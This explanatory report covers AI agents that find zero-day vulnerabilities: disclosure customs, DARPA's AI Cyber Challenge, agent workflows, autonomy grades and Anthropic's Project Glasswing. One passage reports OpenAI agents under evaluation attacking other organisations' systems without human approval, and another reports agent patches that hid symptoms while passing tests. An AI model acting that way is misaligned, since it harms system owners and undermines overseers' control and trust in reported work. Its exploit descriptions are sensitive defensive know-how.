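# Zero-day vulnerabilities found by AI agents, and who decides what happens next

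## Zero-day vulnerabilities and what can be done with one

A zero-day vulnerability is a software security flaw that the software's maintainers do not yet know about. No fix exists because they have had zero days to prepare one, which is where the name comes from. Finding such flaws in widely used programs used to be slow work for skilled people. AI agents, which are language models that run in a loop with tools and choose each step based on the results of the last, now find them too. Silvanovich (2026), in *Policy and Disclosure*, reports that Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used products, now finds several a week in programs where it once found a few a year. Someone then has to choose whether to report each flaw, keep it secret, fix it, publish it or attack with it, and the customs that guide those choices predate AI agents.

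### One flaw, from mistake to fix

In an invented example, a small server program lets other computers check that it is still running. A computer sends it a word and the length of that word, say "hello" and 5, and the server sends five letters back. The programmer forgot to make the server compare the stated length with the real one. If someone sends "hello" and states a length of 5,000, the reply contains "hello" and the next 4,995 characters in the server's memory, which may include another user's password.

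*The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* defines a vulnerability as a condition or behaviour that lets someone violate a security policy, even an unwritten one. The guide comes from CERT/CC, a centre at Carnegie Mellon University that helps people who find vulnerabilities and software makers deal with each other. Many bugs are not vulnerabilities. For example, a server that mistakenly sent "hello" back in capitals would have a bug, but nobody could gain anything by it.

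A proof of concept demonstrates that the flaw is real, here with one request that brings back more letters than it should. An exploit uses the flaw for an attack, for instance with a program that repeats the request all night, picks passwords out of the replies and logs in with them. The line between the two is blurry, since a good demonstration may need little work to become an attack. A patch fixes the flaw, here by adding the missing comparison. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reporting flaws in AI systems, reserves the word "incident" for an event that has already caused harm, loss or a breach of policy, so none of these is yet an incident.

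The flaw exists from the day the programmer writes the faulty line, and everyone who runs the server has it, but the danger is small while nobody knows about it. Schneier (2001), in the computer security newsletter *Crypto-Gram*, describes the danger as a curve over time. It rises when someone discovers the flaw and again as word spreads. It rises by orders of magnitude when someone writes an automatic exploit, because people with no skill can then use it. A patch lowers the danger, but never to zero, because many computers go unpatched. Schneier calls the area under this curve the "window of exposure", and disputes over disclosure are largely about how to shrink that area.

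Suppose a well-meaning researcher finds the missing comparison and writes to the maintainer, the person or team responsible for the server. The maintainer first triages the report, checking that it is true, new and serious and deciding how urgent it is, then writes, tests and releases a fix. Until the release, the operators, the organisations that run the server, don't know about the flaw and can't protect themselves from it. If a criminal has found the same flaw, the operators are open to an attack that no available update can stop.

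Releasing a fix does not end the exposure either. Silvanovich calls the time between a fix's release and a user's installation of it the "patch gap". Her colleague Willis (2025) describes an earlier delay, the "upstream patch gap", in which one company or project has a fix ready but the makers of products that contain its code have not yet adopted it. Project Zero's *Reporting Transparency* table includes two contrasting cases. The team reported a Windows flaw to Microsoft on 5 October 2026. Microsoft fixed it eight days later, and the first user's device was protected that same day. The maintainers of FreeType, a font-drawing library used in many other products, fixed a flaw on 22 April 2026, the day it was reported. More than six months later, the table still listed the date of the first protected device as unknown.

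A patch also reveals the flaw it fixes. Anyone who compares the old and new versions of the example server will see an added length check and can work out what happened without it. Project Zero (2019) therefore treats a public source-code patch as usually equivalent to public disclosure, even if nobody has labelled it as a security fix. Silvanovich argues that language models have now made this comparison so quick that zero time between patch and attack is "a reasonable, though imperfect, model of attacker behavior". However, *SoK* (2026), a survey of what language models can do in vulnerability research, finds that the time from disclosure to attack has not yet shortened noticeably. It relies on the catalogue of exploited flaws kept by the US cybersecurity agency CISA, which lists a flaw only once there is reliable evidence of an attack and so can miss flaws that are exploited quietly. Silvanovich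 is describing what attackers can do and what a vendor should plan for, not how often attackers do it. On either view, an operator who is slow to update is at risk, because the flaw is still in the system and anyone can find its details.

### What a finder can do with it

The finder is the person or organisation that discovers a flaw, or that runs the agent that discovers it. The finder then has seven possible actions, though an official patch needs the maintainer. The table lists them roughly from easiest to hardest to undo.

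| Action | With the example server | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm it | Send the false length to a private test copy | Complete: nothing has left the finder's machine |
| Build an exploit | Write the program that collects passwords | The finder can delete the code, unless someone has copied it |
| Tell the maintainer | Send a private report | None, but the maintainer has good reason to keep it quiet |
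| Tell others privately | Warn a few large operators or a government | None, and each recipient may pass it on |
| Patch it | Release a version with the length check | The maintainer can withdraw the code, but not what it gave away |
| Publish it | Post the details for anyone to read | None |
| Use it | Take passwords from somebody else's server | None, and the victims had no part in the choice |

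A finder can also do nothing. CERT/CC's *Disclosure Choices* includes this option and gives the usual reason for it, the hope that nobody malicious will find a flaw that nobody mentions. It is hard to know how well this works, because flaws kept secret leave no public record. The finder can still report the flaw later, but it remains in the meantime, and an attacker may find it first.

Taking one of these steps does not settle whether to take the next. Syed and Khan (2026) argue in *PHP2Shell and the Future of AI-Discovered Vulnerability Disclosure* that permission to send a private notice should not imply permission to publish. A finder may have credible but incomplete evidence that justifies telling the maintainer privately but not making a public announcement.

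### Who may claim a say

A decision right is the recognised authority to allow, refuse or delay one of these actions. The finder knows about the flaw first, so in practice starts with most of the choices. The maintainer controls the official patch. Operators decide when to install it, and they and their users suffer the loss if an attack comes before then. CERT/CC adds the coordinator, a go-between that helps when a maintainer does not answer or when many companies share the same flaw. It also notes that one organisation often fills several of these roles. A government may act as coordinator, ask for early warning, or want to keep the flaw for its own intelligence services.

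When AI is used, the model's developer also has a role, because it decides what the model will do and for whom. Anthropic's *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) mentions a programme in which the company adjusts Claude's safeguards for security professionals who apply, so that they can do legitimate defensive work. The agent also affects what happens through its trained limits, which are the refusals and habits the model acquired in training. Nobody has given an agent the right to decide, but whether or not it refuses to write an exploit, its response has the effect of a decision.

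### Secrecy, full disclosure and the deadline

In the early years of computing, people who found a flaw privately told the software's maker, or vendor, and waited. CERT, which began work in 1988, collected reports, checked them, alerted vendors and published the details once a fix was available. Schneier complains that this gave vendors no reason to hurry. Many flaws went unfixed for years, and some vendors threatened researchers who wanted to speak publicly. Frustration with this led to full disclosure, the practice of publishing all the details to everyone at once, sometimes without telling the vendor first.

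Scott Culp, who managed Microsoft's security response centre, called this "information anarchy" in an essay of October 2001. He could point to Code Red and Nimda, malicious programs that appeared after researchers had shown how the flaws behind them worked. Schneier agreed that attackers read the same mailing lists as everyone else, and he thought it irresponsible to hand out easy-to-use exploits. But Culp's case depended on the researcher who publishes a flaw being the first to find it, and Schneier replied that attackers had sometimes already known about a flaw for months or years.

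So the dispute depended on two factual questions: how likely it is that an attacker already has the flaw or soon will, and whether vendors fix flaws that haven't been made public. Schneier's later essay, *Full Disclosure of Security Vulnerabilities a 'Damned Good Idea'*, offers an economic explanation of how vendors behave. Users bear most of the damage from a flaw, so a vendor treats it as a public relations problem and acts when the publicity becomes painful. The compromise was to give the vendor time to fix a flaw before publishing it. Schneier approves, but says this works only as long as publication remains a real threat.

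That compromise is the core of coordinated disclosure, which *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) describes as the standard practice today. The finder reports the flaw privately, directly or through a coordinator. Those who know then keep it secret for an agreed period, called an embargo, while the maintainer prepares a fix. The details come out when the fix is ready or a deadline passes. Limiting who knows means that most operators hear last, but CERT/CC warns that a leak becomes more likely with every added party and every added week. By default, Project Zero refuses to share its reports with outside organisations that the flaw affects, citing leaks, slower patches and inconsistent rules about who is included.

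Along the way the flaw usually gets a CVE number, so that everyone can refer to it unambiguously. Under the CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026), authorised organisations assign the numbers. They include software companies, open-source projects, research groups and national response teams. The organisation whose remit fits best, often the vendor, gets the first opportunity to assign one. The programme does not require any particular disclosure policy, so a number does not show whether there was an embargo or how long it lasted. A vendor can reserve a number before publication, and *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) uses the days between reservation and publication as a minimum estimate of how long a vendor knew about a flaw before the public did.

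The best-known deadline is Project Zero's 90 days. Before adopting it, the team's researchers had spent more than a decade letting vendors choose when a flaw's details were published, which the team calls "coordinated" disclosure. Many fixes took over six months, and some never came. The team reasoned that delay does harm when attackers also know of a flaw, and evidence was growing that they find or buy many of the same ones. It expected a fixed date to make vendors hurry. Under Project Zero's *90+30 policy*, in force from 2021 until November 2026, a vendor that released a patch within 90 days got another 30 for users to install it before the details were published. For a flaw under active attack, the deadline was seven days instead of 90.

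Vendors mostly met the deadline. By July 2025, the team had published 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch available to users, and it reports that one vendor's response became 40% faster over seven years. The team is evaluating its own policy and has no comparison group, but its figures fit Schneier's account of what makes a vendor act.

One objection to publishing an unfixed flaw is that it puts users in danger. Project Zero answered that the short-term effect on attackers is neutral, because its reports typically cover one link in a chain of flaws. Turning that link into a working attack takes substantial further effort, it argued, and anyone capable of that effort could find another way in. The argument is sound as long as the effort is substantial, which is now in doubt.

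### Slow discovery, and a person at each step

Anthropic says two old assumptions no longer hold: that fixes move at human speed, and that two parties are unlikely to find the same bug independently. It reports more rediscovery as models improve. *When Discovery Outpaces Remediation* (2026) identifies a related assumption, that discovery is scarce. While people and their tools find only a fraction of the hidden flaws, finding more generally helps, because maintainers can patch what they learn about. Once findings arrive faster than anyone can deal with them, finding more doesn't necessarily help.

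Both organisations have responded by cutting their deadlines. From January 2027, Anthropic will allow 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws and 45 for the rest, down from 90, with longer timelines for software that is hard to update. Project Zero now publishes flaws 90 days after reporting them, whether or not a patch exists, and will shorten this to 60 days in February 2027 and 30 in January 2028. It applies the same deadline at every severity because, Silvanovich argues, severity affects how much damage a flaw can do but not whether an attacker finds it.

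Easier discovery gives reasons both to shorten embargoes and to be careful about shortening them. If an attacker is likely to find the flaw anyway, a long embargo gives little protection. But if models also make exploits easier to build, each flaw that becomes public before its fix does more harm than it used to. Vendors raised this with Project Zero, which is why its cuts come in stages. Fixes have also not sped up everywhere. *SoK* looked at 1,417 advisories from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that gives vendors 120 days, and found that the median time from report to release stayed between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026. Google's Chrome browser is a more hopeful case, with median fix times of 16 to 26 days for reports that name an AI system as the finder.

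The customs also assume that a person takes each step. A human researcher who has confirmed a flaw still has to write the report or the exploit, which leaves time to reconsider. An agent can carry out several rows of the table above as consecutive steps in a single run. After confirming the missing length check on a test copy, it may need only a few more steps to build an exploit and send it to somebody else's server. It will stop in between only if a person, a trained limit or the harness (the software that gives the model its tools and instructions) stops it.

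## How AI agents find vulnerabilities

DARPA, the US military's research agency, held the two-year AI Cyber Challenge to see how far software could go in finding and repairing flaws without people. In the final, in August 2025, seven automated systems spent about 143 hours searching open-source software for flaws and patching what they found. The rules barred the teams that built the systems from stepping in.

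### The AI Cyber Challenge

Forty-two teams entered, and each of the seven finalists received $85,000 of cloud computing and $50,000 of language model credit. Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK: DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge*, later went through the systems' code and the organisers' records. ("SoK" stands for "systematisation of knowledge", a kind of survey paper. The *SoK* on language models in vulnerability research is a different one.)

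The final simulated the everyday work of maintaining an open-source project. Sometimes the organisers sent the systems a whole program, as if a maintainer had just released a new version, and sometimes only a change, as if someone had contributed it. A system earned up to two points for an input that made the program fail, and up to six for a patch that removed the fault without breaking anything else, so a system that could only find flaws had little chance of winning. Late answers earned as little as half the points, and too many wrong answers reduced the score.

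The organisers had hidden 63 flaws in copies of real programs. They wrote most of them by hand, using old flaws as models, so that a language model could not recall the answer from its training. Some were not subtle. *AIxCC curl details* (2025) describes one in curl, a widely used tool for moving data over the internet. The organisers added support for an invented protocol called "totallyfineprotocl" [sic] and put a "rather crude" mistake in the new code.

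Together, the systems in the final found 54 of the 63 planted flaws (86%) and patched 43 (68%), according to DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025). A patch took 45 minutes on average. In the semifinal a year earlier, systems found 37% of the planted flaws and patched 25%.

DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* also gives a cost of about $152 per task, which is the cost of one successful submission rather than of finding one vulnerability. A submission could be a proof, a patch, a verdict on another tool's warning or a report tying these together. In the final, the teams spent a total of $359,000 on computing and model use. That is about $5,000 for each of the 72 flaws DARPA counted, planted and real, though several teams were often paying to find the same one.

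To gauge how hard the planted flaws were to find, Zhang and colleagues ran an ordinary fuzzer, a program that feeds another program many altered inputs and waits for a crash. Given the right starting point, it found 34 of the 63. The contestants found 22 that the fuzzer missed, often flaws that required input in a complicated file format or that a recent code change helped locate. The winner, Team Atlanta, built up most of its lead after the second- and third-place systems had stopped working, so the scores reflect reliable engineering at least as much as skill at finding flaws.

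The systems also found flaws that nobody had planted. In August 2025, DARPA counted 18, 12 in Java programs and six in C programs. The teams supplied patches for 11, and the maintainers had meanwhile found and fixed one of the 18 themselves. Zhang and colleagues later listed 25 such flaws, 12 of them with patches.

People reported these flaws to maintainers, because each system ran on an isolated network and had no way to contact them. In *Hack to the Future*, Woeste writes that the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body that had advised the contest, called in the Open Source Technology Improvement Fund (OSTIF), where she works. OSTIF chose a security firm, Ada Logics, to check a list of 27 candidate flaws and send the verified ones to maintainers. Kudu Dynamics, a company involved in the contest, coordinated the work.

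Ada Logics reproduced all 27, but some of them weren't security flaws. Apache POI, a library for reading Office documents, tells users to expect any type of error when they process a document, so the project doesn't count an unexpected error as a vulnerability. Other bugs had disappeared before anyone reported them. According to Woeste, the teams had probably given the projects the small test programs used in the contest before anyone had decided to disclose the bugs, and these programs found the same bugs.

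The finalists then moved to ordinary software. Cybersecurity Dive reports that by March 2026 they had found 83 flaws in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, and that DARPA had paid them $830,000 in further prizes.

### From target to report

Two first-hand accounts from 2026 describe how agents search for vulnerabilities. Security researcher Niels Provos described a workflow built on IronCurtain, his own open-source framework, on the blog of APNIC, the internet address registry for the Asia-Pacific region. Bajaj, Shoshitaishvili and colleagues (2026), in *No, Your Tools Are Not Enough*, report on using agents against operating systems, Windows drivers, device firmware and about 25 web applications. The two workflows divide the work differently but follow much the same order.

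**Choosing targets.** A person picks the software. The agent then maps where it takes in outside input and which older libraries it contains, and narrows the search to the parts and types of flaw that seem most promising. For XNU, the core of Apple's operating systems, Bajaj and colleagues paired each module with each type of flaw and had agents search every combination.

**Reading code.** The agent follows outside data through the program, so it needs readable code. The source code of Windows drivers is mostly secret, so the team first used a decompiler, a tool that turns machine code back into something resembling source code. Good names and data types in the decompiled code noticeably reduced the number of false leads.

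A large program will not fit into a model's working memory. In Provos's workflow, a coordinating agent reads a journal to choose which specialist agent to start next, and never reads the program itself. The other agents can add to the journal but cannot delete from it. Each specialist starts with an empty memory and loads only what it needs.

**Forming a hypothesis.** A useful hypothesis is specific enough for a test to disprove it. For the invented server that returns too many letters, the hypothesis would be that the server doesn't check the stated length, so overstating it will bring back more than the sender's own word. Clues often come from a mismatch between what the programmer meant and what the code does. In XNU, an agent found a comment explaining that the program should reuse a storage area if it was large enough, but the line below reused the area when it was too small. Apple shipped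 that line in September 2023 and fixed it in March 2026. Bajaj and colleagues point out that the bug is trivial to see once you are looking at the line, but that a fuzzer would have needed a rather elaborate set-up to trigger it.

**Testing by running the program.** The agent writes a small test, runs it and observes the result. Provos's workflow starts with the least demanding test, of a single function on its own, then moves to several components together and finally to the complete program on a simulated computer. Some tests take a lot of work to build. To check one network flaw in XNU, an agent had to write its own software for the other end of the connection, because existing software followed the protocol too closely to trigger the flaw.

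**Challenging the result.** A second agent can then check the finding. In the web applications, agents reported more than 200 vulnerabilities, each with a proof of concept they had already run on a local copy. Bajaj and colleagues had another set of agents select those that a remote attacker could exploit. This removed about half, and people reviewed the rest.

The agent writes a report that describes the flaw, lists the affected files, includes the proof of concept and usually suggests a fix. A maintainer could receive it within seconds.

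### Why running the program removes false reports

An agent that only reads code can report a bug that doesn't exist, and the report will look just as convincing as a true one. For example, the agent may correctly see that the server's reply function never checks the length, but miss another function, three steps earlier, that rejects any length over 100. Provos's rule is "Hypothesize statically, validate by execution." Running the test shows whether the bug is real, because the reply contains either five letters or 5,000.

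Bajaj and colleagues found that most of their agents' hypotheses about Windows drivers were false. They could not easily run the drivers, so they used a tool that works out mathematically which paths through a program are possible. It eliminated many hypotheses in which the agents had overlooked a check in another function. In a firmware case, an agent reported that a Bluetooth device used blank encryption keys. The code did contain blank keys, but the agent examined captured radio traffic, found that the device never used that part of the program, and withdrew the report.

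Neither source gives counts of false reports before and after this step, so estimates of its effect rest on the researchers' experience. The effect also depends on the kind of flaw. A memory error usually causes a crash that a machine can detect, but a mistake in access rules causes no crash, so a test for it depends on the agent's understanding of who is meant to have access.

The agents ran every proof of concept for the web applications, and the tests worked as described, but some reports were still false because the agents lacked facts about how people used the software that were not in the code. One finding exposed passwords for cloud services, but only a developer who already had the organisation's credentials could trigger it. In another, one user could see another's data, but the business had deliberately given both users access to it.

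Running the program is a weaker check on patches than on reported flaws. Zhang and colleagues gave a general coding agent, Claude Code, the contest's planted flaws and a proof for each. Its patches for 53 of the flaws passed every automatic test, but human reviewers judged 20 of those patches wrong. Some hid the symptom, for example by putting a fixed limit on a loop that should have ended by itself. Others changed what the program did in ways the tests didn't cover.

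### Where a person could step in

The harness passes each stage's output to the next, so it can pause at any stage and wait for a person's answer.

| Stage | Where the harness could stop and ask | What the person would decide |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing targets | Before the first run | Whether the finder may test this software at all |
| Reading code | Before the agent installs a tool or fetches outside material | Whether to trust the addition |
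| Forming a hypothesis | Before the agent drops an idea untested | Whether the idea deserves a test |
| Running the program | Before a test touches anything beyond a sealed copy | Whether the owner of that system has agreed |
| Challenging the result | Before a finding counts as confirmed | Whether the flaw matters where people use the software |
| Writing the report | Before the report leaves the finder | Whom to tell, and how much |

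Pausing for human review at the hypothesis stage would be tedious, because agents produce a great many ideas and most of them are wrong. Even so, Bajaj and colleagues worry about this stage, because an agent may discard a critical idea without testing it and nobody will know. Review just before the report takes much less work, because testing has already removed most of the candidates. Under OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy*, a security engineer reviews every flaw that an automated system has found before the company discloses it. But review at that point comes too late if a test has already reached into somebody else's computer.

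Agents sometimes need a person's help for practical reasons. The firmware agent needed to observe Bluetooth signals, so it asked the researchers to buy a suitable device and recommended brands and models. A better-equipped laboratory would remove that limit. Deliberate limits on agents are less developed. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a review of 100 peer-reviewed papers, concludes that the field has built agents that can act, but has not yet built agents with clear limits on their authority or behaviour that people can audit.

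### Levels of autonomy and correctness

"Autonomous" can mean very different things in reports about these systems. *SoK* therefore grades results published up to November 2026 on two scales. One, modeled on the levels for self-driving cars, measures how much of the task the system does without a person. The other measures how many of its results are correct.

| Level | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A0 | The system contributes nothing |
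| A1 | It advises a person, who does everything |
| A2 | It carries out steps that a person specifies |
| A3 | It plans and runs the task, but a person prepares each target or helps when it gets stuck |
| A4 | It completes the task on a given target with no human help |
| A5 | It chooses its own targets, works on many of them over long periods and recovers from its own failures |
| C0 | Most results are wrong, so the autonomy level does not count |
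| C1 | Most results are right, but each is still worth checking |
| C2 | Results are right as often as an expert's, or about 90% of the time where no expert rate exists |
| C3 | Results are at expert level on code that experts and fuzzers had already examined for years |

Having a person check the results afterwards does not lower a system's autonomy level. An A4 system may therefore have someone read every report before it goes out, and the grade alone does not show who decided to send it. Correctness here covers only what a system reports. The number of flaws it missed is unknown, because nobody knows how many there are in real software.

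The grades for real software follow. "Partners" means closed systems that only selected organisations can use, and "public" means closed systems that anyone can sign up for. An open-weight model is one that anyone can download and run beyond its developer's control.

| Task | Partners | Public | Open-weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovering a flaw | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
| Validating it | A4, C3 | A4, C2 | A4, C2 |
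| Patching it | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | No direct result |
| Validating the patch | A4, C2 | A4, C1 | A3, C1 |

Claude Mythos Preview, a restricted Anthropic model, has the top grade for discovery. Independent firms assessed 1,752 of its findings and confirmed 90.6%. A security firm confirmed 96% of the findings from Aikido Attack, a publicly available commercial agent. In an October 2026 test, 94.5% of the reports from a published harness running the open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro proved true. That test covered a single production codebase, and each cell in the table records the best result anyone has shown, so an average user with an average harness should expect weaker results.

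The evidence on patching is thinner. By October 2025, Google's CodeMender had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects. The C2 grade is based largely on OpenAI's Defense Factory, a service for partners in which users later reversed only 0.53% of the fixes. Most figures on agents that check patches come from the companies that built the agents. This part of the table most needs outside checking, because many bad patches passed the automatic tests in the contest material.

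*SoK* reports benchmark results separately from these grades, and on the benchmarks open-weight models look even closer to closed ones. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, fixed 80% of a set of publicly known flaws, compared with 81 to 84% for two closed OpenAI models. The open-weight GLM 5.3 built complete exploits for browser engine flaws in 12% of 410 attempts, and Mythos Preview did so in 14%. Across twelve security benchmarks, open-weight models reach the scores of closed ones about eight months later. In these tests, someone has already chosen the target and prepared the environment, which is much of the work in practice.

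*SoK* has direct evidence for A5 only from systems inside AI companies, and only at C1. The best evidence that agents can choose their own targets comes from July 2026, when OpenAI agents under evaluation turned to other organisations' systems without human direction or approval. Over days to weeks, they found and exploited previously unknown flaws in those systems.

### What benchmarks measure

CyberGym, the best-known benchmark of 2025, asks an agent to reproduce known flaws in open-source projects by producing an input that crashes the old version of a program but not the patched one. Agents also came across 17 new bugs, 15 of them zero-days, which was striking at the time because their task was only to reproduce old flaws. Later work has found more. Bajaj and colleagues alone found around 200 different crashes in the Linux kernel with the help of language models, and more than 20 of those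 bugs already have CVE numbers.

The benchmark's design is also dated. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) object in *SEC-bench Pro* that CyberGym gives the agent a description that can name the faulty function, and a narrow entry point where it can succeed by altering bytes without understanding the program. They also object to the scoring, because a strong agent may reach the same flaw by a path that the official patch failed to close. Its input then crashes both the unpatched and patched versions, and the agent gets no credit.

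Their replacement contains 344 known flaws in the Linux kernel and in the JavaScript engines of Chrome and Firefox. An agent has to search millions of lines of code, and a language model judges whether the agent's proof triggers the intended flaw. The best of six configurations, which used OpenAI's GPT-5.5, solved 58%. GLM-5, an open-weight model, solved 13 of the 344, or about 4%.

GLM-5 did badly in Lee and colleagues' test, even though open-weight models nearly matched closed ones elsewhere. The test conditions help explain the difference. GLM-5 is an older model than GLM 5.3, and it ran in a general coding tool, without a workflow designed for finding flaws. The test doesn't show how well the same model could do with a better set-up.

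### Cheaper models and the expert's part

Provos set out to answer that question. Anthropic had presented a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, as a leading example of what Mythos Preview could find. Provos knew the code well because he had added it to OpenBSD, along with the flaw, in November 1998. He ran his workflow on the code using Sonnet 4.6, a model anyone could buy access to.

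The agent found the flaw by reading the code, but it could not start OpenBSD inside its sealed environment, so it delivered a report without proof. Provos then used a stronger public model, Opus 4.6, and with "some manual steering" got it to isolate the trigger and crash a real copy of the system. The replication is only partly convincing because Provos already knew that the flaw existed and where it was, while Mythos Preview had to find it in a large system.

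His later runs are better evidence because there was no known answer to aim for. The workflow found unreported vulnerabilities and other significant bugs in four widely used open-source projects. In one of them, he replaced the Anthropic models with the open-weight GLM 5.1 and changed nothing else. The workflow still found a flaw that had been in a basic software library for 18 years, and produced a proof that confirmed the type of flaw. A run cost about $30 with Sonnet and $150 with Opus. GLM 5.1 cost about as much as Sonnet because it needed nearly three times as many tokens, the small pieces of text by which providers charge.

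Provos concludes that the ability to find vulnerabilities lies in the harness as well as in the frontier model. His results partly support this. They show that a cheaper model can find serious flaws, but not how many it would miss that a stronger model would find. He has withheld the names of the projects while their maintainers prepare fixes. A smaller model he tried could not run the workflow at all, and GLM 5.1 ran on its developer's computers throughout, so this was not yet a search that someone could do at home.

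His role changed during the work. After the first run went off track, he improved the instructions and the journal, and the next investigations ran without steering. These changes in effect put some of his expertise into the harness, so people who lack it can still use it. He still had to help with a full test of a flaw in a media program, because the test machine had too little memory to show the fault. He also worked out the severity of the library flaw with a stronger model, Opus 4.7.

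Bajaj and colleagues needed expert help most when turning a confirmed flaw into an exploit. Their agent, running on Opus 4.6, traced a crash in the Linux kernel to its cause in several hours with no manual effort. It then spent two days trying to exploit the flaw, but the kernel's defences blocked every attempt. A human expert saw that an unrelated part of the kernel could solve the problem. With that suggestion and some advice on technique, the agent completed the exploit, which won a $10,000 prize from Google. The researchers conclude that complex flaws in a well-defended system still need human expertise at critical steps. That was true for Opus 4.6, but *SoK* reports that Mythos Preview could write exploits for browser engines within hours, starting from public patches.

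## Project Glasswing: the model's developer decides

On 7 April 2026, Anthropic announced a language model, Claude Mythos Preview, and said it had no plans to release it to the public. At the launch, it gave access to eleven organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software. The launch statement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said that the model could outdo all but the most skilled people at finding and exploiting flaws, and that other developers would soon have models as good. Anthropic wanted the organisations behind the most important software to search their code for flaws before attackers could.

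The company promised participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. After the free period, participants would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens.

Anthropic did not train Mythos Preview specifically for security work. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) traces the model's skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy. The improvement was greatest in writing exploits. Opus 4.6, the company's next-best model, had turned a set of patched Firefox flaws into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. In the same experiment, Mythos Preview produced 181 working exploits. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training set the model to work overnight and had a complete exploit by morning.

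### Old flaws in well-tested software

Carlini and colleagues used a simple harness. They put the program and its source code in a container cut off from the internet and gave the model an instruction of about a paragraph, asking it to find a vulnerability. The model rated each file from 1 to 5 for how likely it was to contain an interesting bug. Separate agents then each examined one file, starting with the highest-rated.

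The best-known result is the 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD that Provos later found again with a cheaper model. OpenBSD keeps track of which parts of a transmission the other computer has confirmed receiving. When a new confirmation arrived, the code checked that the end of the confirmed range was valid but didn't check the start. This was harmless on its own, but the agent worked out that an absurd starting point would make two later comparisons both give the wrong result. The system would then follow a path that should have been impossible, and crash. Anyone who could connect to an OpenBSD machine could have crashed it this way repeatedly.

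The team ran its agents on OpenBSD about a thousand times for a total of under $20,000, which also produced several dozen other findings. The run that found this flaw cost less than $50, but nobody could have known beforehand which run would find it, so the total is a fairer measure of the cost.

FFmpeg, a library that many services use to handle video, had a 16-year-old flaw. The program divides each picture into numbered slices and keeps a table of which slice each part belongs to. In that table, the number 65,535 means "no slice yet". Ordinary video has only a handful of slices per picture, so no real slice gets that number. But somebody could build a picture with enough slices that one does, and the program would then write outside its own memory. The underlying mistake dates from 2003, and a rewrite in 2010 turned it into a vulnerability. Automated tests had run the flawed line of code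 five million times without catching the problem. The model found this flaw and several others over several hundred runs, which cost roughly $10,000. Carlini and colleagues do not consider the slice flaw critical, because they think an attacker would struggle to build a working exploit from it.

A more dangerous flaw was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library used on billions of devices. The model built an exploit that forged the certificates browsers use to identify websites, so a fake bank site would have looked genuine. The maintainers of all three programs have since released fixes.

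### How much of this was new

Some people doubted that Mythos Preview was as dangerous as Anthropic suggested. A month after the launch, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that security specialists were calmer than governments, whose officials were meeting banks to assess the risk. In June, the research group Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), which gives different answers for exploiting flaws and for finding them.

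To measure exploitation ability, Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and plotted the models' scores over time. Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead. Some commentators had judged the two models about equal, which Epoch AI attributes partly to tests of an earlier, weaker version of Mythos Preview and partly to benchmarks on which both models were already close to the maximum score. The exploitation result agrees with *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, in which the UK government's AI Security Institute found significant improvement on simulated multi-step attacks.

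Skill at finding flaws was harder to measure, because models already scored near the maximum on the suitable benchmarks. Epoch AI instead counted the high- and critical-severity flaws on public record from 21 notable organisations. The counts exceeded the 2025 baseline by 142% in April and 262% in May. But Project Glasswing had also provided a great deal of free computing, and organisations that search more will find more flaws, even with the same model.

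Two pieces of evidence suggest that earlier models were already good at finding vulnerabilities. AISLE, a startup, claims that even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased, though recognising a flaw is easier than finding it in a large program. In curl, whose maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners, Mythos Preview found one low-severity vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model's advantage in discovery is probably that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious, which still saves people a lot of work.

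If that is right, withholding the model mainly limited people's ability to turn the flaws into attacks. It did little to hide the flaws, since other tools could find many of them.

### What the partners found

The partners' findings and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software are separate sets of results, and far more is public about the scans.

Anthropic's update of 22 May, also called *Project Glasswing* (2026), reported that after one month the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity. The update credits this total to the partners alone in one sentence and to the partners and Anthropic together in another. Most partners had found hundreds each. Cloudflare, whose network carries traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150, over ten times as many as it had found in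 Firefox 148 with Opus 4.6.

In October, Reuters' *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* (2026) reported that Project Glasswing had helped uncover more than 100,000 vulnerabilities. BriefTea's summary of the Reuters story, *Anthropic expands AI program for security teams to find software flaws*, dates them to between April and July. Because only the May total was limited to serious flaws, the two figures do not show a tenfold rise.

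Mozilla could fix so many flaws quickly because it both found them and maintained the code. Anthropic saw the same pattern with Claude Security, its scanning product for businesses. Users fixed more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks with a weaker model, Opus 4.7, largely because they were working on their own code and didn't need anyone else to agree to the fixes.

### What Anthropic found in open-source software

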